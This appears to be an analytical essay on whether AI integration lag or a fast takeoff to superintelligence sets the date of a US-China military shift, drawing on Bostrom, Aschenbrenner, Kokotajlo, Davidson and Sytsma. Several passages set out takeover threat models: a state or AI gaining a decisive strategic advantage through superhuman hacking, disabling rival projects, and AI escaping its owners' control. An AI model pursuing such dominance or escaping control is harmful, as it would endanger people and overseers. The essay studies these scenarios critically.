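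There is some historical evidence for this. Scharre cites Stephen Biddle's research on land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that opponents' military technology was on average less than three years apart. Gaps of months would have been ordinary in those wars, and Scharre infers that methods mattered more than having the newest equipment.

Cyber attack is an important exception, because a small team can use a better hacking tool without retraining an army. In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, delayed the release of its Mythos model because it feared attackers would use it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark estimated that the best cyber abilities of that time would be freely available within 12 to 18 months. A state that could put such a tool to work in a few weeks would have most of that period to use it.

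### The forecast that follows

For fleets, air forces and brigades, this reasoning implies slow change. Suppose China and the United States both get human-level AI in 2030, and China needs eight years to integrate it while the United States needs ten. By 2034 China is 50 percent finished and the United States 40 percent. The gap is widest in 2038, at 20 percentage points, and closes by 2040. The United States could narrow it at any point before then by integrating AI faster.

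Such a shift would also be visible in advance, at least in outline. Analysts could count drones, watch exercises and notice when a rival reorganised its staffs. Scharre wants the Pentagon to track its own computing power and how heavily its people use AI models, which would show whether it was adopting AI. Rivals would see less of this. Horowitz warns that a state can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier but cannot observe its progress in AI, and will tend to assume the worst.

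A date forecast of this kind should change when *L* changes, for instance after a war or a large purchase. A better model should hardly change the forecast unless it also makes integration easier.

### Does AI stay near human level for long enough?

The forecast assumes that in 2038 armed forces are still integrating roughly the AI they had in 2030. Most of the scholars whose work supports the forecast did not set out to defend that assumption. Horowitz limited his 2018 article to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, which he expected to matter most for armed forces over the following two decades. He left out AGI, adding only that one country was unlikely to gain a lead in it that others could never close. Ding and Dafoe compare AI with electricity, which did not improve its own generators. Their evidence is relevant to *L* but not to *G*.

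*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay by two analysts, argued that superintelligence was probably not imminent because the best models still reasoned shallowly and lacked long-term memory. This described the models of mid-2025. Less than a year later, Anthropic was holding back Mythos, and the essay's list of weaknesses is now too old to settle how long AI will stay near human level. The essay also argued that even transformative AI would spread slowly, and that argument does not depend on the list.

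The historical cases show how much the argument depends on the assumption. Integration sets the date only if *G* is longer than *L − W*. If conversion takes three years, as before, each case implies a minimum length for takeoff.

| Case | Time taken | Shortest takeoff that lets integration finish first |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers, from *Argus* to Pearl Harbor | 23 years | 20 years |
| Radio in the US Navy | About 15 years | 12 years |
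| Average major US weapon programme | 12 years | 9 years |
| The Pentagon's faster route | 5 years | 2 years |
| Drones in Ukraine | About 4 years | 1 year |

The figures for weapon programmes run only to the first usable capability, so full integration would take longer. Even with these figures, the stronger the evidence that integration is slow, the longer AI has to stay near human level for integration to set the date. An argument based on the carrier case requires a takeoff of more than twenty years. An argument based on Ukraine requires only a little over one year, but then the balance could shift about four years after human-level AI arrives, which is much less gradual than the usual forecast.

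A defender of the forecast can argue that *W*, the conversion time, is also long, since a long enough conversion would cancel the effect of even a six-month takeoff. New weapons designed by a superintelligent system would still need factories, tests and trained crews. The case therefore depends on both how soon superintelligence arrives and whether it could shorten those steps.

AI will probably also keep improving while armed forces integrate it, even in a slow takeoff of ten years. Carrier aircraft improved greatly within a decade in the 1930s, and navies with decks and trained crews could replace old aircraft with better ones. Networks and trained officers would likewise carry over to a stronger model, so integration can shorten conversion. However, test results would not carry over, and commanders might have to rewrite doctrine that assumed a weaker system.

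## The case that superintelligence arrives first

Armed forces that need eight or ten years to absorb human-level AI may never finish, because much stronger systems could arrive partway through. If so, *G + W* is shorter than *L*, and the arrival of superintelligence determines when the military balance shifts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine, which predicts that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

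Three works supply most of the argument. Bostrom set out the theory in *Superintelligence* (2014). Aschenbrenner applied it to the United States and China in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which includes *The Free World Must Prevail*. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, accept much of the reasoning but warn states against acting on it.

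The argument has four steps. AI becomes able to do AI research. Progress then speeds up so much that the takeoff interval shrinks to a year or less. Superintelligence speeds up military research in the same way. The first country to build superintelligence then fields weapons that its rivals cannot counter.

### How AI research could speed itself up

AI research is easier to automate than most work because it happens on computers. A researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, writes code to test it and interprets the result, without needing a robot or a laboratory. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner estimates that by the end of 2027 the available chips could run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers, and that these systems might soon work at ten to a hundred times human speed.

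Automating AI research, the first step, does not require full human-level AI. A system could run a laboratory's research while being bad at planning convoys, and Aschenbrenner expects automated research to remove such weaknesses quickly. The acceleration could therefore be well under way before an army has a human-level system to integrate.

The second step in the argument is that automated researchers would speed up AI progress. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, which would add up to a 100,000-fold gain over ten years. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could achieve that gain in one year, and compares it to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from human level. He assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because researchers would still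 have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a tenfold speed-up to show how a decade of AI development could fit into a year.

Progress might instead fade as good ideas become harder to find. Aschenbrenner replies that leading laboratories improved their algorithms a hundredfold in four years while their research staff grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold improvement lets a laboratory run a hundred times as many AI researchers, and the next hundredfold improvement takes only ten times the effort, each improvement supplies more research effort than the next one requires. But his staffing figure is a guess, and the laboratories' computing power also grew enormously in those years. If the extra chips produced much of the progress, extra researchers alone would produce less than he calculates.

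Bostrom shows how the feedback could work without any assumed speed-up. Suppose people put a constant effort *h* into improving a system, and its ability *I* doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with past improvements in hardware and software. Growth then follows d*I*/d*t* = *hI*. Once the system adds its own ability to the effort, the equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = (*h + I*)*I*.

At the crossover point, where *I* equals *h*, total effort has doubled. The next doubling of ability takes 7.5 months, and ability has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The solution is

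*I*/(*h + I*) = ½e^(*ht*),

where *t* is the time since crossover. The right-hand side reaches 1, which means infinite ability, after exactly one of the old doubling times. If ability had been doubling every six months before crossover, the thousandfold rise would take just under six months. Physical limits would stop the growth well short of infinity, and Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. Its result depends on the system becoming easier to improve as it gets better, in inverse proportion to its ability.

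Aschenbrenner also describes a slower scenario, in which the last tenth of a researcher's job proves hard to automate. AI then makes research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 times as fast a year later, and 10 times as fast in 2028 or 2029. In his main forecast, going from fully automated researchers to vastly superhuman AI takes about a year, and at most a few years.

### From AI research to weapons

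In the third step, the acceleration spreads from AI to everything else, including weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Aschenbrenner imagines the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than ten years. A military would go from horses and trenches to modern tank forces in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons.

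Some military uses might need little new equipment. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, lists technology research and hacking among the abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world. Somebody would still have to build any weapons that came from the research, but hacking could turn an enemy's own networks against it.

The fourth step can have two outcomes, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance" and "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance can subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, while a state with a strategic monopoly can also defeat their nuclear forces. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure might give its owner subnuclear dominance. That would be enough to shift the military balance, but only a strategic monopoly would amount to a decisive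 strategic advantage.

### The Gulf War as a measure

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with at least as many troops, tanks and artillery pieces as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many soldiers as entrenched defenders. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost. Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons, night sights and early stealth aircraft.

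His claim that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive follows from arithmetic. If a century of military progress takes ten years, each year of lead equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The last column of the table shows a much faster rate for comparison.

| Lead on superintelligence | Technology gap at 10 times the old pace | Technology gap at 100 times the old pace |
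|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

If military technology advanced ten times as fast as before, a country would need a lead of two to three years to match the technology gap of the 1991 Gulf War. A three-month lead would equal 2.5 years of progress at the old pace, about the average gap between opponents in the land wars that Biddle studied. For a three-month lead to match the Gulf War gap, military technology would have to advance about a hundred times as fast as before.

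The table also equates designs with weapons. By 1991 the coalition's main tanks and stealth aircraft had been in service for years, and their crews were far better trained on their equipment than most Iraqi crews were on theirs. A government with 25 years' worth of new designs and no production line would have a much smaller advantage. The quantity of weapons matters too. Aschenbrenner's more recent example is an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles. The heavy use of Patriot missiles in the Iran conflict of 2026 suggests that such a defence is hard to sustain.

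Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Aschenbrenner also cites the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Hernán Cortés and about 500 Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire. When a reader raised the same example in Grace's reading group, others answered that the Spaniards also had help from epidemics, hostages and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could recruit human allies too. This is a fair point, but it means the example is about diplomacy as much as technology, and great powers today know far more about each other than the Aztecs knew about Spain.

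### Could a lead of months be enough?

Aschenbrenner writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because one side might have superintelligence while the other still had roughly human-level AI. He suggests that the leading side might not even need to deploy its superintelligence widely, since superhuman hacking could shut down the rival's forces and a limited number of drones could threaten the rival's leaders.

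Bostrom had worked out the timing ten years earlier. In his example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months ahead of the next. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches crossover. Bostrom concludes that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and a chance to make it permanent by disabling other projects. With a four-month lead, about the gap that the AI Futures Project estimates between American and Chinese systems, the leader would still reach strong superintelligence a month before its rival reached crossover.

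But the rival in Bostrom's example gets its own superintelligence in month 18, which leaves the leader six months to use its advantage. If both countries take three years to turn superintelligence into weapons, the leader's weapons will go unmatched for only about six months, as in the earlier model. A lead of months is decisive only if the leader can use some capability, most plausibly hacking, before the lead ends, or if it uses those months to pull further ahead.

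Past races suggest that leads of this length are common. Bostrom compared the United States and the Soviet Union on six technologies, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found gaps of 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Three of the six were shorter than a year, so in a one-year takeoff the second country would have started before the first had finished. Even the longest gaps did not bring world domination, including the 49 months when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

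Even Aschenbrenner allows for a conversion time as well as a lead of months, since he expects militaries without superintelligence to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". If that means three years, a one-year takeoff shifts the balance in year 4, four years before armed forces with an eight-year integration lag would finish integration. If it means six, the balance shifts in year 7, one year before they would finish.

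Superintelligence could therefore determine when the military balance shifts even if a short lead isn't decisive. This requires only that *G + W* is less than *L*, and the slow adoption of radio and aircraft carriers makes that more plausible because it suggests *L* could be long. However, whatever makes *L* long may also make *W* long. New weapons would go through the same procurement offices and to the same commanders as human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues report a similar doubt, that even the most brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production.

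### What a short interval does not prove

If takeoff lasts one year, armed forces will have integrated little human-level AI by the time superintelligence arrives, and a country more than a year behind will not have begun its own takeoff. The third and fourth steps do not follow from a one-year takeoff alone.

To speed up military research tenfold, superintelligence has to overcome delays that barely affect AI research. Aschenbrenner expects AI research to speed up first because it needs no physical work, whereas a new torpedo needs test firings, materials and a factory. He accepts that progress in other fields would take years, and thinks robots could add a few years of delay. A forecaster can therefore use a short interval to estimate when superintelligent weapons research could begin, but it gives little indication of how quickly that research would produce results.

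The leader also has to keep its advances to itself. The economist Robin Hanson, in a critique on his blog Overcoming Bias, notes that Bostrom's account of takeoff assumes the leading project does not share its innovations. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American laboratories were so insecure that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or steal the finished AI itself and start its own intelligence explosion.

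Paul Christiano, in a reply that Grace published with her summary, argued that new technologies usually spread through the world before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. His estimate is a strong objection to a company taking over the world but a much weaker one to the United States overtaking China, because the American government can draw on about a quarter of the world economy and needs to outdo only a few rivals.

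Those rivals may also develop countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that these could defeat some of the proposed ways of neutralising nuclear forces, even if the attacker were superintelligent. Such measures could also work in conventional war. For example, an army that expected superhuman hacking could disconnect its most important systems, though it would then fight less efficiently.

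Finally, the AI has to do what its owners want. Amadori and colleagues say the belief that it will do so separates the dominance doctrine from the view that superintelligence will escape control altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues think losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people run automated AI research at full speed with today's safeguards. The military balance might still change suddenly in that case, but not in favour of the country that built the system. Safety work also takes time. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, which would use up a four-month lead.

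### Katzke and Futerman's conditions

Katzke and Futerman ask what would have to be true for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage, but they do not claim that it would. They aim to show that a race would be extremely dangerous even if its supporters were right that the winner would gain this advantage.

Their main condition is that superintelligence brings an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. They compare this to nuclear weapons, which changed the balance at once. If AI spread gradually through economies, like the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage, because others could develop and spread the technology themselves. A state might still gain one from gradual progress if nobody competed or interfered with it, which they think unlikely. Rivals who saw the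 advantage coming could interfere with the project, and the new capability would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

The leap they describe is in military capability, so a leap in AI is not enough. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in six months, but the resulting weapons reached the field one type at a time over the next ten years, rivals would have time to copy or counter many of them. The military balance would then change gradually despite the fast takeoff. A fast takeoff therefore meets their condition only if AI advances also quickly become weapons in the field, or if the first new weapon is decisive on its own.

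They add that a decisive advantage is dangerous to seek because it requires an AI's abilities to grow extremely quickly. In theory, that is when the risk of losing control of the AI is highest.

### A forecast with little warning

Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031. Armed forces would then be about one year into an eight-year effort to integrate human-level AI. If the first important military use of superintelligence is software, the balance could shift within months, while each side's fleets, air forces and brigades still looked much as they did in 2029. A forecaster who compared those forces every year would find little change and badly misjudge the balance.

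A longer conversion time would give more warning. If new weapons took three years to reach the field, the shift would come in 2034, when integration would be half finished. Rivals might see new factories and test ranges on satellite images before then, but they could not be sure what the weapons would do.

Small changes in equipment during the first year or so would fit both the view that superintelligence sets the date of the military shift and the view that integration does, so they are weak evidence for either. The pace of AI research is a better test. Aschenbrenner's slower version gives rough dates for twofold, threefold and tenfold speed-ups in that research, and a forecaster who relies on it should forecast a later shift if these come late. A large order of drones should hardly affect the forecast unless it shortens the time needed to field new weapons.

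Outsiders may struggle to run this test, because laboratories can keep their best systems and the speed of their research secret. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Two governments could then go to war, each expecting to win.

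## The case that a gradual takeoff can still give a decisive lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) put the chance at 30 percent or more that a single project would be able to dominate everyone else, even in a gradual takeoff. He accepted Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many competing projects and no sudden leap. If he was right, a rival six months behind the leader in a five-year takeoff may not stay roughly level, and the military balance could shift faster than armed forces adopt AI.

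### Why a shorter lead might be enough

Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance against the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was decisive then, a lead of three years should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years (less than four months) when it is 100 times faster.

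No great power gained a thirty-year lead over the others in the industrial era. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship that outclassed all earlier ones, in 1906, and Germany had its own by 1909. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy cannot keep secrets for thirty years, but a single AI project might keep them for a few months or years. Britain, for example, tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but smugglers carried the blueprints out.

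A project could get ahead of its rivals while producing only a tiny share of the world's new ideas. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 useful ideas a year, the leading project keeps 20 of its own secret, and the next project keeps 15. Both can use the published ideas, so the leader gains five ideas on its rival every year. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies becoming secretive early in the takeoff, with one of them a year ahead. Leaks and sales might cut that lead to six months, but by then, he wrote, six months would equal 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. Applying his own speed-up of 10 to 100 times to six months gives only 5 to 50 years.

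The claim about thirty years is also weaker than it looks. Like Aschenbrenner's use of the Gulf War, it equates ideas with finished weapons, since the Germany of 1939 would have brought its tanks and aircraft. German forces would have struggled to find fuel, because the oil industry of 1910 was much smaller. Winning battles also doesn't guarantee control. The United States drove the Taliban from power within months in 2001 with far better technology, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

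### Leads in ideas and leads in calendar time

Kokotajlo later found a different mistake, which none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he explained that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and its rival lacks, and the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position.

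His toy model assumes that a project's progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, each project's stock grows exponentially at the same rate *k*. A rival with *B* ideas then reaches the leader's present stock of *A* after

ln(*A/B*)/*k*

years, and this figure never changes, because *A* and *B* grow in proportion. The gap *A − B* meanwhile gets larger and larger. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating one after the other on a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead on the motorway.

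Projects share many of their ideas. If the leader makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries in-house and takes 90 percent from public work, most of its acceleration comes from ideas that speed up its rival equally. The gap in capability between them grows slightly, but the rival needs much less time to cover it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the rival is 50 ideas behind and gains 100 a year, so it trails by about six months. Over the next few years, both projects' stocks of ideas grow tenfold, and the rival now gains about 1,000 a year. If in-house research is equally productive at both projects, the leader's advantage in ideas grows by a factor of 10^*s*, where *s* is the share of the leader's new ideas that it finds in-house.

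| Share of new ideas found in-house | Lead in ideas after the speed-up | Lead in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 6 months |
| 50% | 158 | About 2 months |
| 30% | 100 | About 5 weeks |
| 10% | 63 | About 3 weeks |

A leader that shares nothing still has its six-month lead once progress is 60 times faster, but that lead now amounts to 3,000 ideas, or thirty years of progress at the old pace. With a 10 percent in-house share, its lead would by then have grown from 50 ideas to about 75. This is why Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

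He withdrew the original argument but still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during such a takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common. He no longer believed that the leader would find it easy to keep its lead. He also guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for this, and in the table a 30 percent share only doubles the lead in ideas, so such a company would have to start much further ahead or have some other advantage.

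### Companies and countries

Christiano's objection was mainly about companies. A company that refuses to sell its innovations earns less than competitors that do, and those competitors can reinvest the money and overtake it. Kokotajlo had answered that investors sometimes pay for years of losses, as Google's parent company did for the AI lab DeepMind. But in an economy growing at ten times the normal pace, backers who were rich at the start may be poor three years later compared with the firms that sold their products.

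A government can tax the whole growing economy and spend the money on a project that shares nothing with outsiders, so it doesn't depend on sales the way a company does. Christiano accepted the argument for states, writing that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo, who quotes this in his review, was surprised that they agreed this much. He still worried about companies, because he thought one could gain control of a government through lobbying and activism without fighting it.

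Shared ideas remain a problem even with state funding. A government that wanted to keep a calendar lead would have to stop its own companies from publishing and selling much of what they discovered.

### Do leaks and theft speed up too?

The argument also depends on how quickly rivals learn secrets. In 2019 Kokotajlo expected research to run 10 to 100 times faster but leaks and successful spying to increase only a little, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. He noted that even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

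A rival that steals everything the leader knows once a year, and discovers nothing itself, is never more than a year behind. At today's pace of research, it misses at most one year's progress. If research runs ten times faster and thefts still happen once a year, it can miss up to what would take ten years at today's pace. If thefts also happen ten times as often, the rival is at most about five weeks behind and misses no more than it does now.

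Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. AI could help with hacking and with reading stolen code, but recruiting a human spy and getting them into a trusted job may take as long as ever. AI could also help defenders find the spy. Kokotajlo said he was not confident about this part. After his correction, he expected slow leaks to help the leader but did not know whether they would offset the effect of shared ideas.

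Much of what rivals learn from a leader is not stolen. Tom Davidson gives the example of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that spent more computing time on harder problems, in his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks the announcement alone, which included a graph of how o1's performance rose with computing time, made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train a model on the answers of a better one that is on sale, a method called distillation.

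American companies are now trying to stop some of this. In *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why American large models are ahead again"), Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) writes that the restrictions force Chinese developers to rely more on their own models, data and training methods. In Kokotajlo's model, this would raise the in-house share, which would help the leader keep its calendar lead. DW (2026) reports that accusations of intellectual property theft are adding to tension between the United States and China, so the outcome may also depend on how hard each government tries to protect or obtain the technology.

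### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also turn a lead into dominance by growing faster than everyone else. Davidson starts from the observation that steady exponential growth preserves the relative size of economies. If America's economy is eight times Britain's and both grow at 2 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. AGI might change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with

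*Y(t)* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the pace. An economy that is 50 percent larger grows 50 percent faster.

In a hypothetical example, two blocs that do not trade or copy each other start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, growing at 6 and 4 percent a year. Each bloc's growth rate then rises in proportion to its output. The larger bloc has 69 percent of output after ten years and 86 percent after fifteen, yet the smaller one reaches any given level of output 8.3 years after the larger one. As with the two cars, a fixed lead in time becomes a very large lead in size.

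Trade makes this harder for a single country. If America has a quarter of world output and the countries producing the rest trade freely with one another, those countries grow faster than America. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he suggests that a similar gain could take America to about 70 percent. America and its allies already have more than half.

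A leader would also have to give up some trade, at least for a time. No country can make advanced chips alone, so a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this if its economy were about to double every year or faster.

Davidson takes copying more seriously as an objection. Cognitive work done by AI is most valuable alongside factories, materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI systems might therefore show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and the robots would then build more robots there. Stopping this would mean blocking sales that American companies badly wanted to make. Davidson thinks a bloc of democracies might block them to outgrow authoritarian states, extending today's limits on chip exports, and that a small group that had seized power in a coup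 might also do so.

If a country did get far ahead, it might make the lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth. Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would go to war to prevent any of this, so his argument is about what the economics would allow.

### When an economic lead lasts

Sytsma, in his RAND report on decisive economic advantage, works out when a lead grows and when it fades. His model has a leader and a follower. The gap in the quality of their AI is *x*, and the gap in how widely they use it is *z*. Once the leader's initial head start has ended, and if chips are plentiful, the gaps change at the rates

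d*x*/d*t* = *λₓx* + *βz* and d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *λ_z z*.

The two *λ* terms describe how each gap changes by itself. If *λₓ* is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and at −0.14 the gap halves in about five years. If it is positive, the gap grows faster as it gets larger, as in an intelligence explosion. The term *β* measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and *ρ* measures how much improvements in AI increase its use.

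When both *λ* terms are negative, the lead fades if *λₓλ_z* is greater than *βρ* and grows if it is smaller. Suppose both are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.9, as in one of Sytsma's examples, their product is 0.81, and even a small lead grows without an intelligence explosion.

A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use AI. But if the leader spends its extra income on chips faster than the follower can, the shortage protects its lead. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

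He ran 4,000 simulations with a wide range of values. Between 39 and 62 percent of runs produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. The lead faded in about a fifth of runs, and extending the head start from three months to two years hardly changed that share. The longer head start did make a hundredfold gap more common, raising the share of runs that produced one from 46 to 62 percent when investment responded quickly.

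These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for *λₓ*. He drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which gave about five eighths of the runs an intelligence explosion. He reached the upper limit by assuming, among other things, that a quarter of the leader's gain from automated research would stay out of its rival's hands. That assumption is largely about how quickly secrets leak. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had an intelligence explosion and only 82 did not.

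In a summary of the report, Sytsma gives a median of 14.5 years for runs without an intelligence explosion to reach a hundredfold income gap, compared with about ten years for runs with one, though some of those took only three. If armed forces need eight years to integrate human-level AI, most of these gaps would come after integration was complete. A smaller income gap could affect military spending much earlier.

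Sytsma also tested having the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong effort to slow the leader's research and restrict its chips prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of the runs with one. Earlier, weaker action often did better than later, stronger action. The model leaves out allies and third countries, which could help the follower or trade with both sides.

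### How far behind are Chinese models?

The actual gap between American and Chinese models gives a starting value for the lead. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested about two months. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

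Other reports from 2026 make the gap look almost closed, mostly because they compare scores rather than dates. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October.

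The gap between two models' scores depends heavily on how hard the test is. On one mathematics test in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a task that involved rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. The gap can be large in areas with direct military uses. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

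Measuring the gap in months has problems too, because new models come out at irregular intervals. If a Chinese model's score falls between those of two American models, measuring from the older American model gives a longer gap than measuring from the newer one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and compare the lines, as CAISI does.

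The gap between American and Chinese models may have begun to widen in late 2026. Qi notes that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best American model scored 65. The firm had just made the index harder, and Kimi had ranked fourth in the world on the old version, so some of the change comes from the test. Qi thinks the new version is better because it includes more long and difficult tasks. He suspects American laboratories are pulling ahead by using AI to improve AI. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a smaller gap of 11 to 12 points and reports that Kimi took 93 days to match one American model.

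Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the gap could reach nine months, which would still be within the range since 2023. The evidence for a longer lead in time is therefore thin, but there is better evidence for a larger lead in ability, for the reason Kokotajlo gave. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A seven-month lead equals about 8 points at the faster pace and 3.5 at the slower one.

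These comparisons cover only released models, not the laboratories' unreleased work. If the true lead is seven months, it would equal thirty years of progress at the earlier pace only if progress became about 50 times faster. A nine-month lead would require progress about 40 times faster. China would also have to remain that many months behind when progress reached that speed, which is less likely if most new ideas are still public.

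## Evidence on how long the interval will be

AI research could run fifty times faster than it does today only if AI did most of it. Estimates of the takeoff interval therefore start with a model of how research would proceed once AI systems are doing it. Nobody can test such a model against a real takeoff, so forecasters estimate its parameters from the history of software and, since 2026, from laboratories' records of how much research their own systems do.

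### Does one improvement pay for the next?

As in Aschenbrenner's argument, each software improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

Forethought's papers on what it calls a software intelligence explosion reduce this to one number, *r*. It is how many times software performance doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If *E* is all the effort so far and *S* is software performance (how much useful AI work a chip can do), then *S* is proportional to *E*^*r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of performance. Each doubling of performance takes

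2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If *r* is 2, the second needs about 1.4 times as much research, but there are now twice as many researchers, so it takes only 2.8 months, and the third takes two. If *r* is 0.5, the second doubling needs four times as much research. With twice as many researchers, it takes eight months and the third takes sixteen, so progress soon becomes very slow.

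Values nearer to 1 are more plausible. Every case in the table starts with a doubling that takes four months. The last column is close to the 100,000-fold gain that Aschenbrenner expects from automated researchers in one year.

| *r* | Second doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Time to a 130,000-fold gain (17 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 8.2 years | 32 years |
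| 1 | 4 months | 3.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 2.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If *r* is 2, the number hardly matters, because the later doublings take almost no time. If *r* is 0.8, the interval could be eight years or thirty-two, depending on the number of doublings.
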